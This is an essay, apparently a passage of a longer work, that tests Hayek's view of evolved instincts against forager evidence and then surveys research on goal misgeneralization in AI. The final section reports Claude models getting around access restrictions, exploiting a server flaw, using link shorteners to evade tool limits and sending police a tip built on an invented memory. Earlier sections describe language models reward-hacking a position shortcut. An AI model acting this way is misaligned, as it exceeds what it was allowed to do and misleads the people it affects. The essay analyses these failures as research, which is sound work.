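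Evidence of trade bears more directly on his claim. People in northern California were wary of strangers and guarded their property, yet neighbouring tribes exchanged acorns for river fish. Shell beads and good obsidian, a volcanic glass that breaks into very sharp edges, passed from hand to hand over long distances. A trader could approach another tribe's village, announce himself and ask for his trading partner. Anyone who robbed him would eventually have to pay compensation, perhaps after a war. Among the Yurok, Hupa and Karok, all rights belonged to individuals, and every injury had a price in goods. A mediator with no power to compel anyone helped the parties agree.

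These foragers had property, compensation and a form of money, which are similar to the learned rules that Hayek thought supported the extended order. Hayek could reply that the foragers had also learned their rules, perhaps recently. Boyd and Richerson cite the view that this individualistic system developed in the past few centuries from clans with powerful chiefs. The Californian case shows that people can live by such rules without farms or cities, but it doesn't show that anyone has an innate preference for them.

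### How far back the evidence goes

Almost all of these cases come from the Holocene, the warm period of the last 11,700 years, which is too recent to have shaped the instincts in question. Boyd and Richerson also acknowledge that their sample was not random, because they looked for cases where they expected to find them.

The older evidence is weaker. At Gran Dolina, a cave in Spain, butchered bison bones about 400,000 years old point to at least two mass kills. At Salzgitter-Lebenstedt in Germany, Neanderthals killed a large number of reindeer about 54,000 years ago, probably in a single hunt. Archaeologists can't count the hunters at either site, so they infer that there were many from the number of animals or the width of the valley that people would have had to block.

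The evidence is weakest for Africa, where it matters most because any disposition that all people share was presumably present before modern humans spread out of the continent about 60,000 years ago. Evidence from two Kenyan sites is consistent with communal hunting, but also with other explanations. In the Congo Basin, people still hunt with nets in groups that sometimes exceed 60, but the hunters in each group all come from one band. Nobody has observed large communal hunts or warfare among the best-studied foragers of Africa's open country, the Ju/'hoansi (or !Kung) of southern Africa and the Hadza of Tanzania. Large hunts are also more common at latitudes above 30 degrees, where herds migrate with the seasons and people need thick hides.

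Boyd and Richerson reply that anthropologists have met African foragers mainly in very dry or very wet places, because herders took over the moist grasslands thousands of years ago. This is a fair explanation for the lack of evidence, but it doesn't supply any.

They also consider whether large-scale cooperation did happen but was too rare to affect human psychology. They answer that even a seasonal hunt can matter a great deal if it provides the hides and fat people need to survive the winter, and that a few hundred thousand years would have given selection plenty of time to discourage joining large groups if doing so was harmful. The argument about hunting works well for people in cold climates but is less convincing for populations that did not face deadly winters.

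### Whether small, equal bands were typical

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge the standard picture of the past on different grounds. They call this picture the nomadic-egalitarian model. In this model, people before farming lived in small mobile bands, owned little, shared food, had no strong leaders and did not take part in large collective projects. Much of the model comes from the 1966 symposium Man the Hunter and later fieldwork among groups such as the !Kung and the Hadza.

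These hunter-gatherer groups may be poor models of the human past because farmers and states had already changed them. In the 1920s, Bantu-speaking herders moved into !Kung territory, and state-backed Tswana headmen took control of it. Reports by two early observers suggest that the !Kung once had hereditary leaders whom people regarded as the owners of the waterholes. The Penan of Borneo, who looked like an extremely primitive hunting people, seem to have lived as they did to collect forest products for Chinese traders. Average camp sizes also hide a lot of variation. Nine !Kung camps in 1964 ranged from 9 to 117 residents. Among the Mbuti of the Congo, camps averaged about 36 people for bow hunters and 150 for net hunters.

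Singh and Glowacki propose that people lived in many kinds of society throughout the Late Pleistocene (about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago). They draw on findings from 34 regions of the world and 27 archaeological sites, but their main argument is an inference from ecology. Recent foragers tended to settle down, form larger communities and rank people by status where food was plentiful and predictable, as on rich coasts. People already lived off such coasts by about 120,000 years ago, so some of them probably built similar societies. This inference is reasonable, but it is not direct archaeological evidence of ranked societies from that time. It also doesn't show how many people lived this way, which matters because selection depends on numbers. If one person in fifty lived in a ranked coastal village and the rest lived in bands, Hayek's picture would be nearly right.

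On this evidence, both kinds of band Hayek described, one sharing by rank and the other by need, may well have existed, and neither was the only environment that shaped human dispositions. A disposition that evolved under such varied conditions is likely to be flexible, so that people share in some settings and defer or compete in others.

Many foragers also changed their way of life with the seasons. Some Arctic groups spent the summer in small mobile camps and the winter in large settled villages, and the Wik-Mungkan of northern Australia moved about in the dry season and settled in the wet season. Foragers who switched every year were used to living in what Hayek called two sorts of world, though they lived among people they knew in both.

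### Obsidian at Olorgesailie

If trade is old enough, a liking for it could itself be an instinct. The most often cited evidence of early trade comes from Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* (Brooks et al., 2018) dates the sites there to about 295,000 to 320,000 years ago, close to the origin of our species. The toolmakers obtained stone from at least 25 to 50 km away. Figures for the farthest obsidian sources range from 88 to 95 km, and the higher figure comes from *The onset of human innovation, social networks, and the use of color* by Rick Potts, who leads the excavations. Earlier people there made their handaxes from stone no more than 5 km away.

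Potts has a good reason to think the obsidian passed between groups. People who walked that far with a valuable stone would have kept sharpening and reusing it until only tiny fragments remained, but some of the sites contain very large quantities of it. According to Science News' *Ancient climate shifts may have sparked human ingenuity and networking* (2018), 42% of more than 3,400 stone artefacts at one site were obsidian.

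Even so, stone can travel without trade. People can fetch it themselves, carry it when they move camp, receive it from relatives or take it by force. Hawks, in *Did Acheulean hominins have long-distance obsidian trade?*, points out that 100 km is only two or three days' travel, and warns against inferring trade networks from a handful of finds. Olorgesailie has much more obsidian than that, but the point about distance still applies. McCoy and Carpenter (2014), in *Strategies for Obtaining Obsidian in Pre-European Contact Era New Zealand*, studied Maori sites from a time of constant warfare and concluded that people probably got most of their obsidian directly from natural sources, especially islands within about 60 to 70 km. The Maori had canoes, though, which make heavy loads easier to move. *Neandertal Demise*, a 2014 review of the archaeology, goes further than either and concludes that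 stone people fetched themselves is almost impossible to tell apart from stone they got by exchange.

Brooks suggested that people got obsidian in a way that fell between fetching it themselves and trading for it. She told KQED that nobody would have lasted long by taking other people's obsidian without permission. A group that asks its neighbours for access is on friendly terms with them and perhaps owes them something, but it has not necessarily traded for the obsidian.

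Stone is better evidence of exchange when its source is too far away for anyone to have walked there to get it. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe*, published in January 2026, traces stone tools found in central Spain to sources in south-west France, 600 to 700 km away. The contacts lasted about 1,400 years at the height of the last ice age. The researchers suggest that people exchanged the tools as symbolic objects, to maintain ties with distant groups that could help in bad times.

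If so, the tools were gifts, given to maintain a relationship between partners, whereas the flint axes in Hayek's example went to whoever paid the best price. Selection could have acted on exchange for hundreds of thousands of years and left people with a keen sense of who owes whom a favour, but no feeling for prices.

### Instincts for trading and for resisting bullies

In *Hayek's Mistake*, the political theorist Larry Arnhart (2021) takes the bolder view that trading is an instinct. He treats Olorgesailie as probable evidence of what Adam Smith called the human propensity to "truck, barter, and exchange", and concludes that a market society satisfies human nature and does not have to repress it. There has certainly been enough time for such an instinct to evolve. At 20 years to a generation, 300,000 years is 15,000 generations, thirty times the 500 that Hayek allowed for the period since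 people lived in bands.

However, enough time for an instinct to evolve does not show that one did. People in every known society cook, but this doesn't require a cooking instinct, since people with fire and children to feed will work out how to cook and teach each other. Smith was more cautious than Arnhart. He left open whether the propensity to exchange is an original part of human nature and thought it more likely that it follows from reason and speech. Arnhart also suggests that trade gave modern humans an advantage over Neanderthals, who made their tools from nearby stone. But *Neandertal Demise* found no significant difference in how far Neanderthals and Middle Stone Age Africans moved their stone.

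The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2015), in *The Egalitarian Species*, gives a different account of what evolved. He accepts that foragers were strongly egalitarian, drawing heavily on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described how they gang up on anyone who tries to dominate them. Gaus argues that the disposition behind this equality was resistance to bullying and a readiness to follow impartial norms and expect others to follow them. Nobody can feel close to a million strangers, but a rule against pushing people around can protect them as easily as it protects twenty neighbours, so on Gaus's account the old disposition can support a large society.

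This account also changes how we see food sharing. If each hunter makes a kill on one day in four, a hunter who eats only his own meat has none on 75% of days. If ten hunters share and their luck is independent, all of them fail on only about 6% of days (0.75¹⁰). Sharing is then a form of insurance that even a fairly selfish hunter would want. If sharing in the band was mostly insurance, it points towards a minimum income, which Hayek accepted, as Gaus notes, rather than towards the policies he called atavistic.

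Other evolutionary thinkers share the premise about bullying but reach a more interventionist conclusion. In *Hayek Deserves a New Paradigm, Not Old Ideological Categories*, Wilson, Kadar and Roth (2015) reply to Searles that small human groups cooperate so well because they can suppress bullies and other disruptive competitors. In their view, this ability broke down as societies grew, and institutions, generally governments, should restore it on a larger scale. Hayek wanted people to restrain small-group morality in public life, whereas Wilson and colleagues see a well-run village as a model for the world.

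A dislike of being bossed around doesn't favour either side in this dispute, because it could turn people against a central planner who sets their wages or against an employer who dismisses them on a whim. Gaus calls the state the original tool of the bosses who destroyed the egalitarian ethos when farming became established, but he thinks it worth asking whether a modern democratic state fits that ethos better.

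### Zero-sum thinking about trade

People's beliefs about trade give Hayek's side better support. The economist Paul Rubin uses the term "folk economics" for the economic ideas of people without training in the subject. Arnhart reports Rubin's observation that ordinary people often treat trade as zero-sum, failing to see that a voluntary exchange can benefit both sides.

Suppose an axe is worth 2 units to its owner and 5 to a neighbour. If the neighbour buys it for 3, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 2, so both are better off even though nobody has made a new axe. An onlooker sees only the buyer pay 3 units and may conclude that the seller has profited at the buyer's expense. That reasoning would be correct for a carcass, because if a band has 40 kg of meat and one family takes an extra 10, the others have 10 less. People whose ancestors mostly watched others divide carcasses might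 well apply the same reasoning to a market.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen developed this kind of explanation in *Folk-economic beliefs* (2018). They argue that popular beliefs about the economy reflect more than random ignorance, because mental systems that evolved for life in small groups, such as those for detecting cheats and tracking rival coalitions, make some beliefs feel obvious. When a politician presents trade as a contest between nations, people tend to think of the other country as a rival group, and its gain feels like a threat. This fits Hayek's brief remark that people must also curb their hostility to outsiders.

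A widespread mistake need not be an instinct, though. The gains from trade are hard to see, so people might misjudge them even without an evolved bias, as they do with compound interest. Some people who oppose imports are not mistaken, since a worker whose plant closes has lost something even if the country as a whole has gained. The case for an evolved bias would be much stronger if children showed it before anyone had talked to them about the economy, or if it were equally common in societies with very different markets.

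Arnhart accepts that there may be some truth in this part of Hayek's argument, but points out that many Americans who agree that trade with China is bad still happily buy Chinese goods at Walmart. Their suspicion of trade affects what they say and perhaps how they vote. Hayek worried mainly about politics, so a bias that affects only votes would still be enough to justify his worry.

### Fairness to strangers in 15 populations

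Experiments with money can show how people behave now. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues ran three games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. The players were anonymous, interacted only once and played for a day's local wage.

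In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to take what is offered. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker has half as much money as the first two players have to divide, and can pay a fifth of their own money to punish a mean division. The divider then loses three times what the onlooker paid. If the divider keeps 90 out of 100 and the onlooker pays 10 out of 50, the divider ends up with 60. Players who cared only about money would offer as little as they could get away with and would never pay to punish.

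Henrich and colleagues measured market integration as the share of its calories that a household buys rather than grows, hunts or fishes. This ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. They found that people in more market-integrated communities offered more, even when the analysis controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. An extra 20 percentage points of market integration went with an offer about 2 to 3.4 points higher. If the relation is linear, people in a community that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in one that buys none. Belonging to Islam or Christianity went with a further 6 to 10 points, though less consistently across the games. Larger communities punished low offers more.

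The people who depend most on markets gave the most to someone they could not identify. This fits reasonably well with Hayek's general view that people have to learn how to treat strangers. Henrich and colleagues think that norms about fair dealing spread together with markets because they make exchange between strangers safer and cheaper. On one reading, the finding counts against Hayek's claim that the market requires people to hold back from helping others, but he was describing a choice between strangers and needy neighbours, which the games did not offer.

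The results count against the idea that an inborn rule makes everyone kind to strangers by mistake. If such a rule alone determined offers, the Hadza and the Missourians should have made similar ones. But the results cannot show that people have no inborn disposition, because a single inborn rule, such as "share when people around you usually share back", would produce different behaviour in different places. Every player was also an adult with decades of local experience, so the games measure the combined effect of instinct and learning, and nobody can separate the two.

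These results provide even less evidence about foragers. The Hadza were the only population in the sample who lived entirely by foraging, and also the only one in which nobody belonged to a world religion. Although 2,148 people took part, the researchers used community averages for market integration, so they had 16 to 30 values for that measure, depending on the game.

### Replications and doubts about the games

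*Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a 2013 review, counts 24 societies in two projects that found the link between markets and fairness. The projects are not fully independent, since the 2010 study was the second round of the first and went back to five of the same populations. The review also reports that researchers found the link among 57 communities in Ethiopia. Customary rights tie members of these communities to their land, so the link there is unlikely to come from generous people moving to places with markets. Markets could still spread more easily where people are already fair to strangers, and Henrich and colleagues expect the influence to run both ways.

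A more basic worry is that the games may mean different things in different places. *Preferences and constraints*, a 2020 article on economic games, offers two explanations for the differences between populations. People's preferences may vary, or an anonymous game played for cash may be a poor measure of preferences among people who seldom use markets and mostly deal with people they know. In the second case, a low offer might reflect confusion more than selfishness. Henrich and colleagues tested every player's comprehension beforehand and found that it made no measurable difference, but someone can understand the rules and still doubt that the other player will remain anonymous.

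Cash seems to matter less than one might fear. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) reports a dictator game played with money, food or everyday objects by 109 Tsimane', who forage and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, and 85 Poles. Both groups shared the different goods in similar ways. The experiment addresses the worry about money but not the one about anonymity.

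Local conditions other than markets also affect generosity. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* describes games with 720 people in 36 villages, in which cooperation depended on how common it was for women to leave their home village. Who lives near whom can therefore influence the results, as can how much food people buy.

### The version of Hayek's claim that survives

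Hayek's claim is most defensible as a claim about how people judge shares, rather than how many people they can cooperate with. In a hunt, a feast or a raid, however large, people can see who contributed and who took too much. None of the forager societies described here had an order in which the choices of many strangers set a person's income without anyone deciding it. If people are disposed to look for the person responsible for a bad share, they may well look for one in a market too. Favouritism towards people they know and suspicion of outsiders are also good candidates for old dispositions that fit a market order badly. Solidarity is a much weaker candidate, since foragers extended it to hundreds of people and often depended on it.

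Even the narrower claim has evidence against it. Gaus mentions the Machiguenga, a small-scale society in the Peruvian Amazon who were among the first people outside the industrial world to play the ultimatum game. Players who received offers seem to have thought it was bad luck that they had not been chosen to make them. They could see that someone had set their share, yet they did not feel wronged. Among the Mapuche of Chile, players considered selfish offers unfair but saw no norm that they ought to enforce. If people don't always get angry at a poor share that someone chose, anger at one that nobody chose can't be an automatic reflex.

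The conflict between instincts and markets therefore looks milder than Hayek's talk of destroying civilization suggests. Californian foragers distrusted strangers but traded with them anyway, under rules that made trade safe. The differences between populations in the games are also easier to explain if people adjust to local norms than if they are constantly holding back a strong contrary urge. But a mild bias shared by millions of voters can still affect an election, and none of the experiments measured how people vote.

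We may not learn for a long time how often our African ancestors gathered in hundreds, or whether people got the obsidian at Olorgesailie through exchange or fetched it themselves. The claim about judging shares is easier to test. Researchers could give young children in many societies the same unequal shares, with a person setting the shares for some children and a process nobody controls setting them for others. If the children protested equally in both cases, whatever kind of economy they were growing up in, the result would support Hayek's claim of an instinct much better than the size of a band can.

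## Goal misgeneralization in trained AI systems

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Engineers can rebuild a system's training environment exactly and change one feature at a time, so researchers can look for this failure in experiments. Similar experiments on mismatch are impossible with people because nobody can recreate the bands that shaped early humans' instincts.

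Most early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Researchers call the system an agent and its way of choosing actions a policy.

### Telling it apart from other failures

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed from one round to the next, and the agent gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a bot partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot, although following was not itself rewarded. The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse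 than a policy of moving at random, even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to stop.

The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but towards the wrong spheres. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of competence is known as capability misgeneralization. A stuck agent usually scores about zero, while one that expertly follows an anti-expert is penalized repeatedly, so keeping its skill made the agent's score worse.

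Designers can also reward the wrong thing. If they had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, it would have scored well by following the anti-expert. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two failures by how the system scores on its training reward. A system with a badly specified reward does something nobody wanted but still scores well, while a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems, because an imperfect goal can also generalize badly.

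Errors in an agent's model of the world and errors in its goals need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate estimate of which outcomes are good. A better model of the world should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if its estimate of what is good is biased, it will plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

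The word "goal" can suggest that an agent has desires, so both groups define the term by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to" precise, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. They tested this in a small grid world with made-up paths for an agent that always walks to where the goal used to be, and for one that wanders at random once it leaves a memorized route. The method gave the first kind of path a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed and the second 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

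Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system and adds the requirement that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the right thing. If the system could not have done the right thing, they count the failure as one of capability.

Both definitions include a bad result, as Lloyd and colleagues' definition of mismatch does, but here the result is bad by the designers' standard. An agent that follows an anti-expert, for example, has only failed to do what its makers intended.

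### How a correct reward can leave a proxy goal in place

A reward can only influence a system through the situations that come up in training. If the intended goal and an unintended one call for the same behaviour in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. The unintended goal is a proxy goal. It does no visible harm until the system meets a distinguishing situation, where the two goals lead to different results.

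Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a traveller's choices. The traveller values a flight at −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 if it flies at night. In one of two lessons, she chooses a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over two one-stop flights, one at night for 4 and one by day for 8. Their values are −10, −12 and −13 respectively, so she has chosen correctly. In the other lesson, she again takes the only non-stop flight.

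Suppose the assistant learns different numbers: +1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and +2 for a night flight. By this formula the three flights in the first lesson are worth 9, 1 and 3, so the assistant would choose the same flight as the traveller. It would also match her choice in the second lesson, so its training score is perfect. Then it has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9. The traveller values them at −3 and −12, but the assistant values them at 3 and 11 and books the expensive night flight. Both lessons were correct, but a dislike of stops was enough to explain her choices, so the lessons didn't show how she felt about price or night flights.

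When two goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the system learns. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn whichever goal is easier, perhaps because it depends on a simpler feature or because it is rewarded more often and so gives more feedback. They compare this to evolution, which favoured having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. The taste for sugar fits this pattern.

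A proxy policy can also win out over the intended one because it starts with a larger share of the system's behaviour. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized system that mixes several fixed policies. Each policy has a strength that determines its share, and training changes that strength at a rate of *w* × (*r* − *m*), where *w* is the policy's share, *r* is its average reward and *m* is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose a proxy policy has a 30% share, the intended policy 20% and a useless policy 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the proxy's strength grows at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the intended policy's at only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, although both earn the same reward. The gap in strength keeps widening for as long as any of the useless policy remains. In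 real networks, training can also change the policies themselves, which this model rules out.

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a small language model that behaved roughly like such a mixture. Half the time it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and otherwise it did the reverse. They then rewarded it only for correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. Training had selected the behavior of answering A questions and refusing B questions, so the model refused B questions without having forgotten the answers. Because the researchers built the model to fail this way, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens naturally.

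Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skill, because an agent that has memorized a sequence of moves breaks down in other environments. Second, a proxy must correlate with the reward in training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet in any complicated task, so they do not help much in predicting where the failure will occur.

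### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They modified simple video games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

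They then varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. When only 2% of levels did, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin, and raising the percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

The two groups' results differ slightly for the agent that never saw a misplaced coin in training. An agent can bump into a coin by accident, so both groups also tested it with the coin made invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, which suggests that the coin still had some influence. In Shah and colleagues' replication, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

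The training levels do not show whether an agent that runs to the end of the level has learned to move right or to reach the wall there. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The system also had a critic, a second part that estimates how good each situation is and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two parts had thus learned different proxies from the same training, though an observer who had seen only the normal levels would have concluded that both had learned to pursue the coin.

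In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped less than it had in CoinRun. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

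They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers meant. Training had rewarded reaching something that was both yellow and a line, and the reward didn't indicate which of these mattered.

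In the keys and chests game, an agent walks through a maze picking up keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for reward even in training, but there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on preventing this failure through the choice of training levels, uses the same game. In its levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests call for nearly the same behaviour. Its levels with 10 keys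 and 3 chests mostly distinguish the two goals.

Of these games, keys and chests most resembles the taste for sugar. Keys, like calories, were useful as a means to something else, and collecting every one made sense only while they were scarce. In CoinRun, by contrast, the right-hand end of the level was useful to the agent only because the coin was there.

These experiments show that the failure occurs and which change to the training prevents it, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and that someone would have to vary many features that stay constant during training to find out how many of them cause it.

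### Correct answers that were always in the same place

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles the coin experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, trained models on 1,266 of them, and rewarded the models for choosing the correct option in the required format. The position of the correct answer varied for some models, but for others it was always option A. Every label in the second set was correct, so checking the questions one by one would not have revealed a problem. But a model trained on that set could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

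The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. After training with varied positions, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters was right 67% of the time and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this shortcut and remained accurate. Size alone therefore does not explain which models learn the shortcut, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure reliance on it during training.

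The models kept much of their mathematical skill despite the drop to 26%, judging by the reasoning they wrote before answering. In one problem, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but it chose option A when 2 was option D. Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning contained the right number while the chosen option was wrong. When the answer had always been A in training, this happened on about 29% of questions for the 1.5-billion model and 19% for the 3-billion one, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer, the rates were 43% and 66%. The exact rate therefore depends heavily on how it is measured, though both measures show the models often reasoned correctly before choosing the wrong option.

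The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The swap shows that the model was responding to the letter A rather than to the idea of killing. However, this was a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

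Finally, the researchers trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers in varied positions. Some recovered almost completely, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. Later training can therefore leave an earlier disposition partly in place.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and it meets Shah and colleagues' capability requirement unusually well, since the model's own reasoning often contains the right answer. It is less obvious that the model has a goal. The CoinRun agent had to jump over pits and avoid monsters to reach the end of the level, whereas choosing A takes no skill and no adjustment to circumstances. Under Langosco and colleagues' test, always giving the same response looks more like a fixed reaction than the pursuit of a goal. "Disposition" therefore describes the result better than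 "goal", though the explanation of how it arose is the same whichever word is used.

### Why safe behaviour carries over less well than skill

AI agents often remain skilful but not safe on tasks that were not part of their training. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer an explanation that does not assume the agent has learned a proxy goal. They argue that the right action changes more sharply from task to task when it must also be safe than when safety is ignored.

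In a hypothetical example, a small drone has to fly straight to a target. If the target moves one metre to the left, the best path shifts by a metre at most. But if there is a forbidden zone in the way, the best safe path goes around the right side of the zone for a target slightly to the right, and around the left side for one slightly to the left, so a small change in the task can produce a completely different path. Someone who has seen only a few targets can guess the straight paths in between quite well, but not the detours.

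Mathematicians measure this sharpness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If a learner knows the right action for one task and meets another task half a unit away, the right action can differ by at most 1 when the constant is 2, and by at most 10 when it is 20. Slutzky and colleagues studied a standard control problem in which a controller keeps a system on course and the safe version must also cope with the worst possible disturbances. They proved that, under certain conditions, the safe controller's constant is at least a certain multiple of the ordinary controller's. The multiple can be arbitrarily large, but for some systems it is below 1, and then the theorem does not guarantee that safety is harder. In their simulations, the safe controller's estimated constant was always larger.

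They also trained agents to imitate teachers, one that carried out the task safely and one that ignored safety. The error is the distance between what the agent does and what its teacher would have done in the same situation. In one experiment, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets, and the safe teacher either avoided forbidden regions or compensated for disturbing forces. In another, a small Llama model handled customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address.

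| Experiment | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The experiments use different units, so their errors can be compared only within each experiment. On unseen targets, the quadcopters with a safe teacher had about six and eight times the error of the one whose teacher ignored safety. But even that quadcopter's error was 75 times as large on unseen targets as on familiar ones, so its skill did not carry over well either. The customer-records experiment is closer to what developers worry about. There, the error rose by only 7% on unseen tasks when the teacher ignored safety, but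 by 57% when the teacher was safe.

This kind of error measures how far an agent departs from its teacher, not how much damage the agent does. Giving an unnecessary warning and omitting a necessary one both count as departures from a safe teacher. The experiments also cover only imitation learning, while many developers use reinforcement learning as well.

If the explanation is right, more training may not correct the problem as easily as it did in CoinRun. A few misplaced coins were enough to correct the CoinRun agent because they distinguished between two simple goals. When a rule changes sharply between neighbouring tasks, there is no single ambiguity that a few examples could resolve. Slutzky and colleagues suspect that more training on a limited set of tasks will not be enough.

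### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported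 earlier that year.

The report shows that Claude took these actions and that most of them required competence. For example, a model that had lost its abilities would not have found a way to run commands on someone else's server. The tip to the police is harder to classify, because Claude filled in the form with an invented memory and may not have understood that anyone would read it.

Goal misgeneralization would explain the workarounds if, in training, Claude had mostly met tasks where it was allowed to use anything it could reach. "Finish the task" and "finish the task by permitted means" would then have earned the same reward, and a site that charges for its data would be a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. This account is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about the training.

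Training may equally have rewarded the wrong thing. If a scoring program gave full marks for data obtained by evading a restriction, Claude learned to do what earned reward, and the fault was in the reward. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic wrote in a September assessment of the earlier security incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Claude might also have mistaken a real site for part of a test. Or it may have learned to respect restrictions on familiar tasks and failed to extend this to new ones, as one would expect from Slutzky and colleagues' results.

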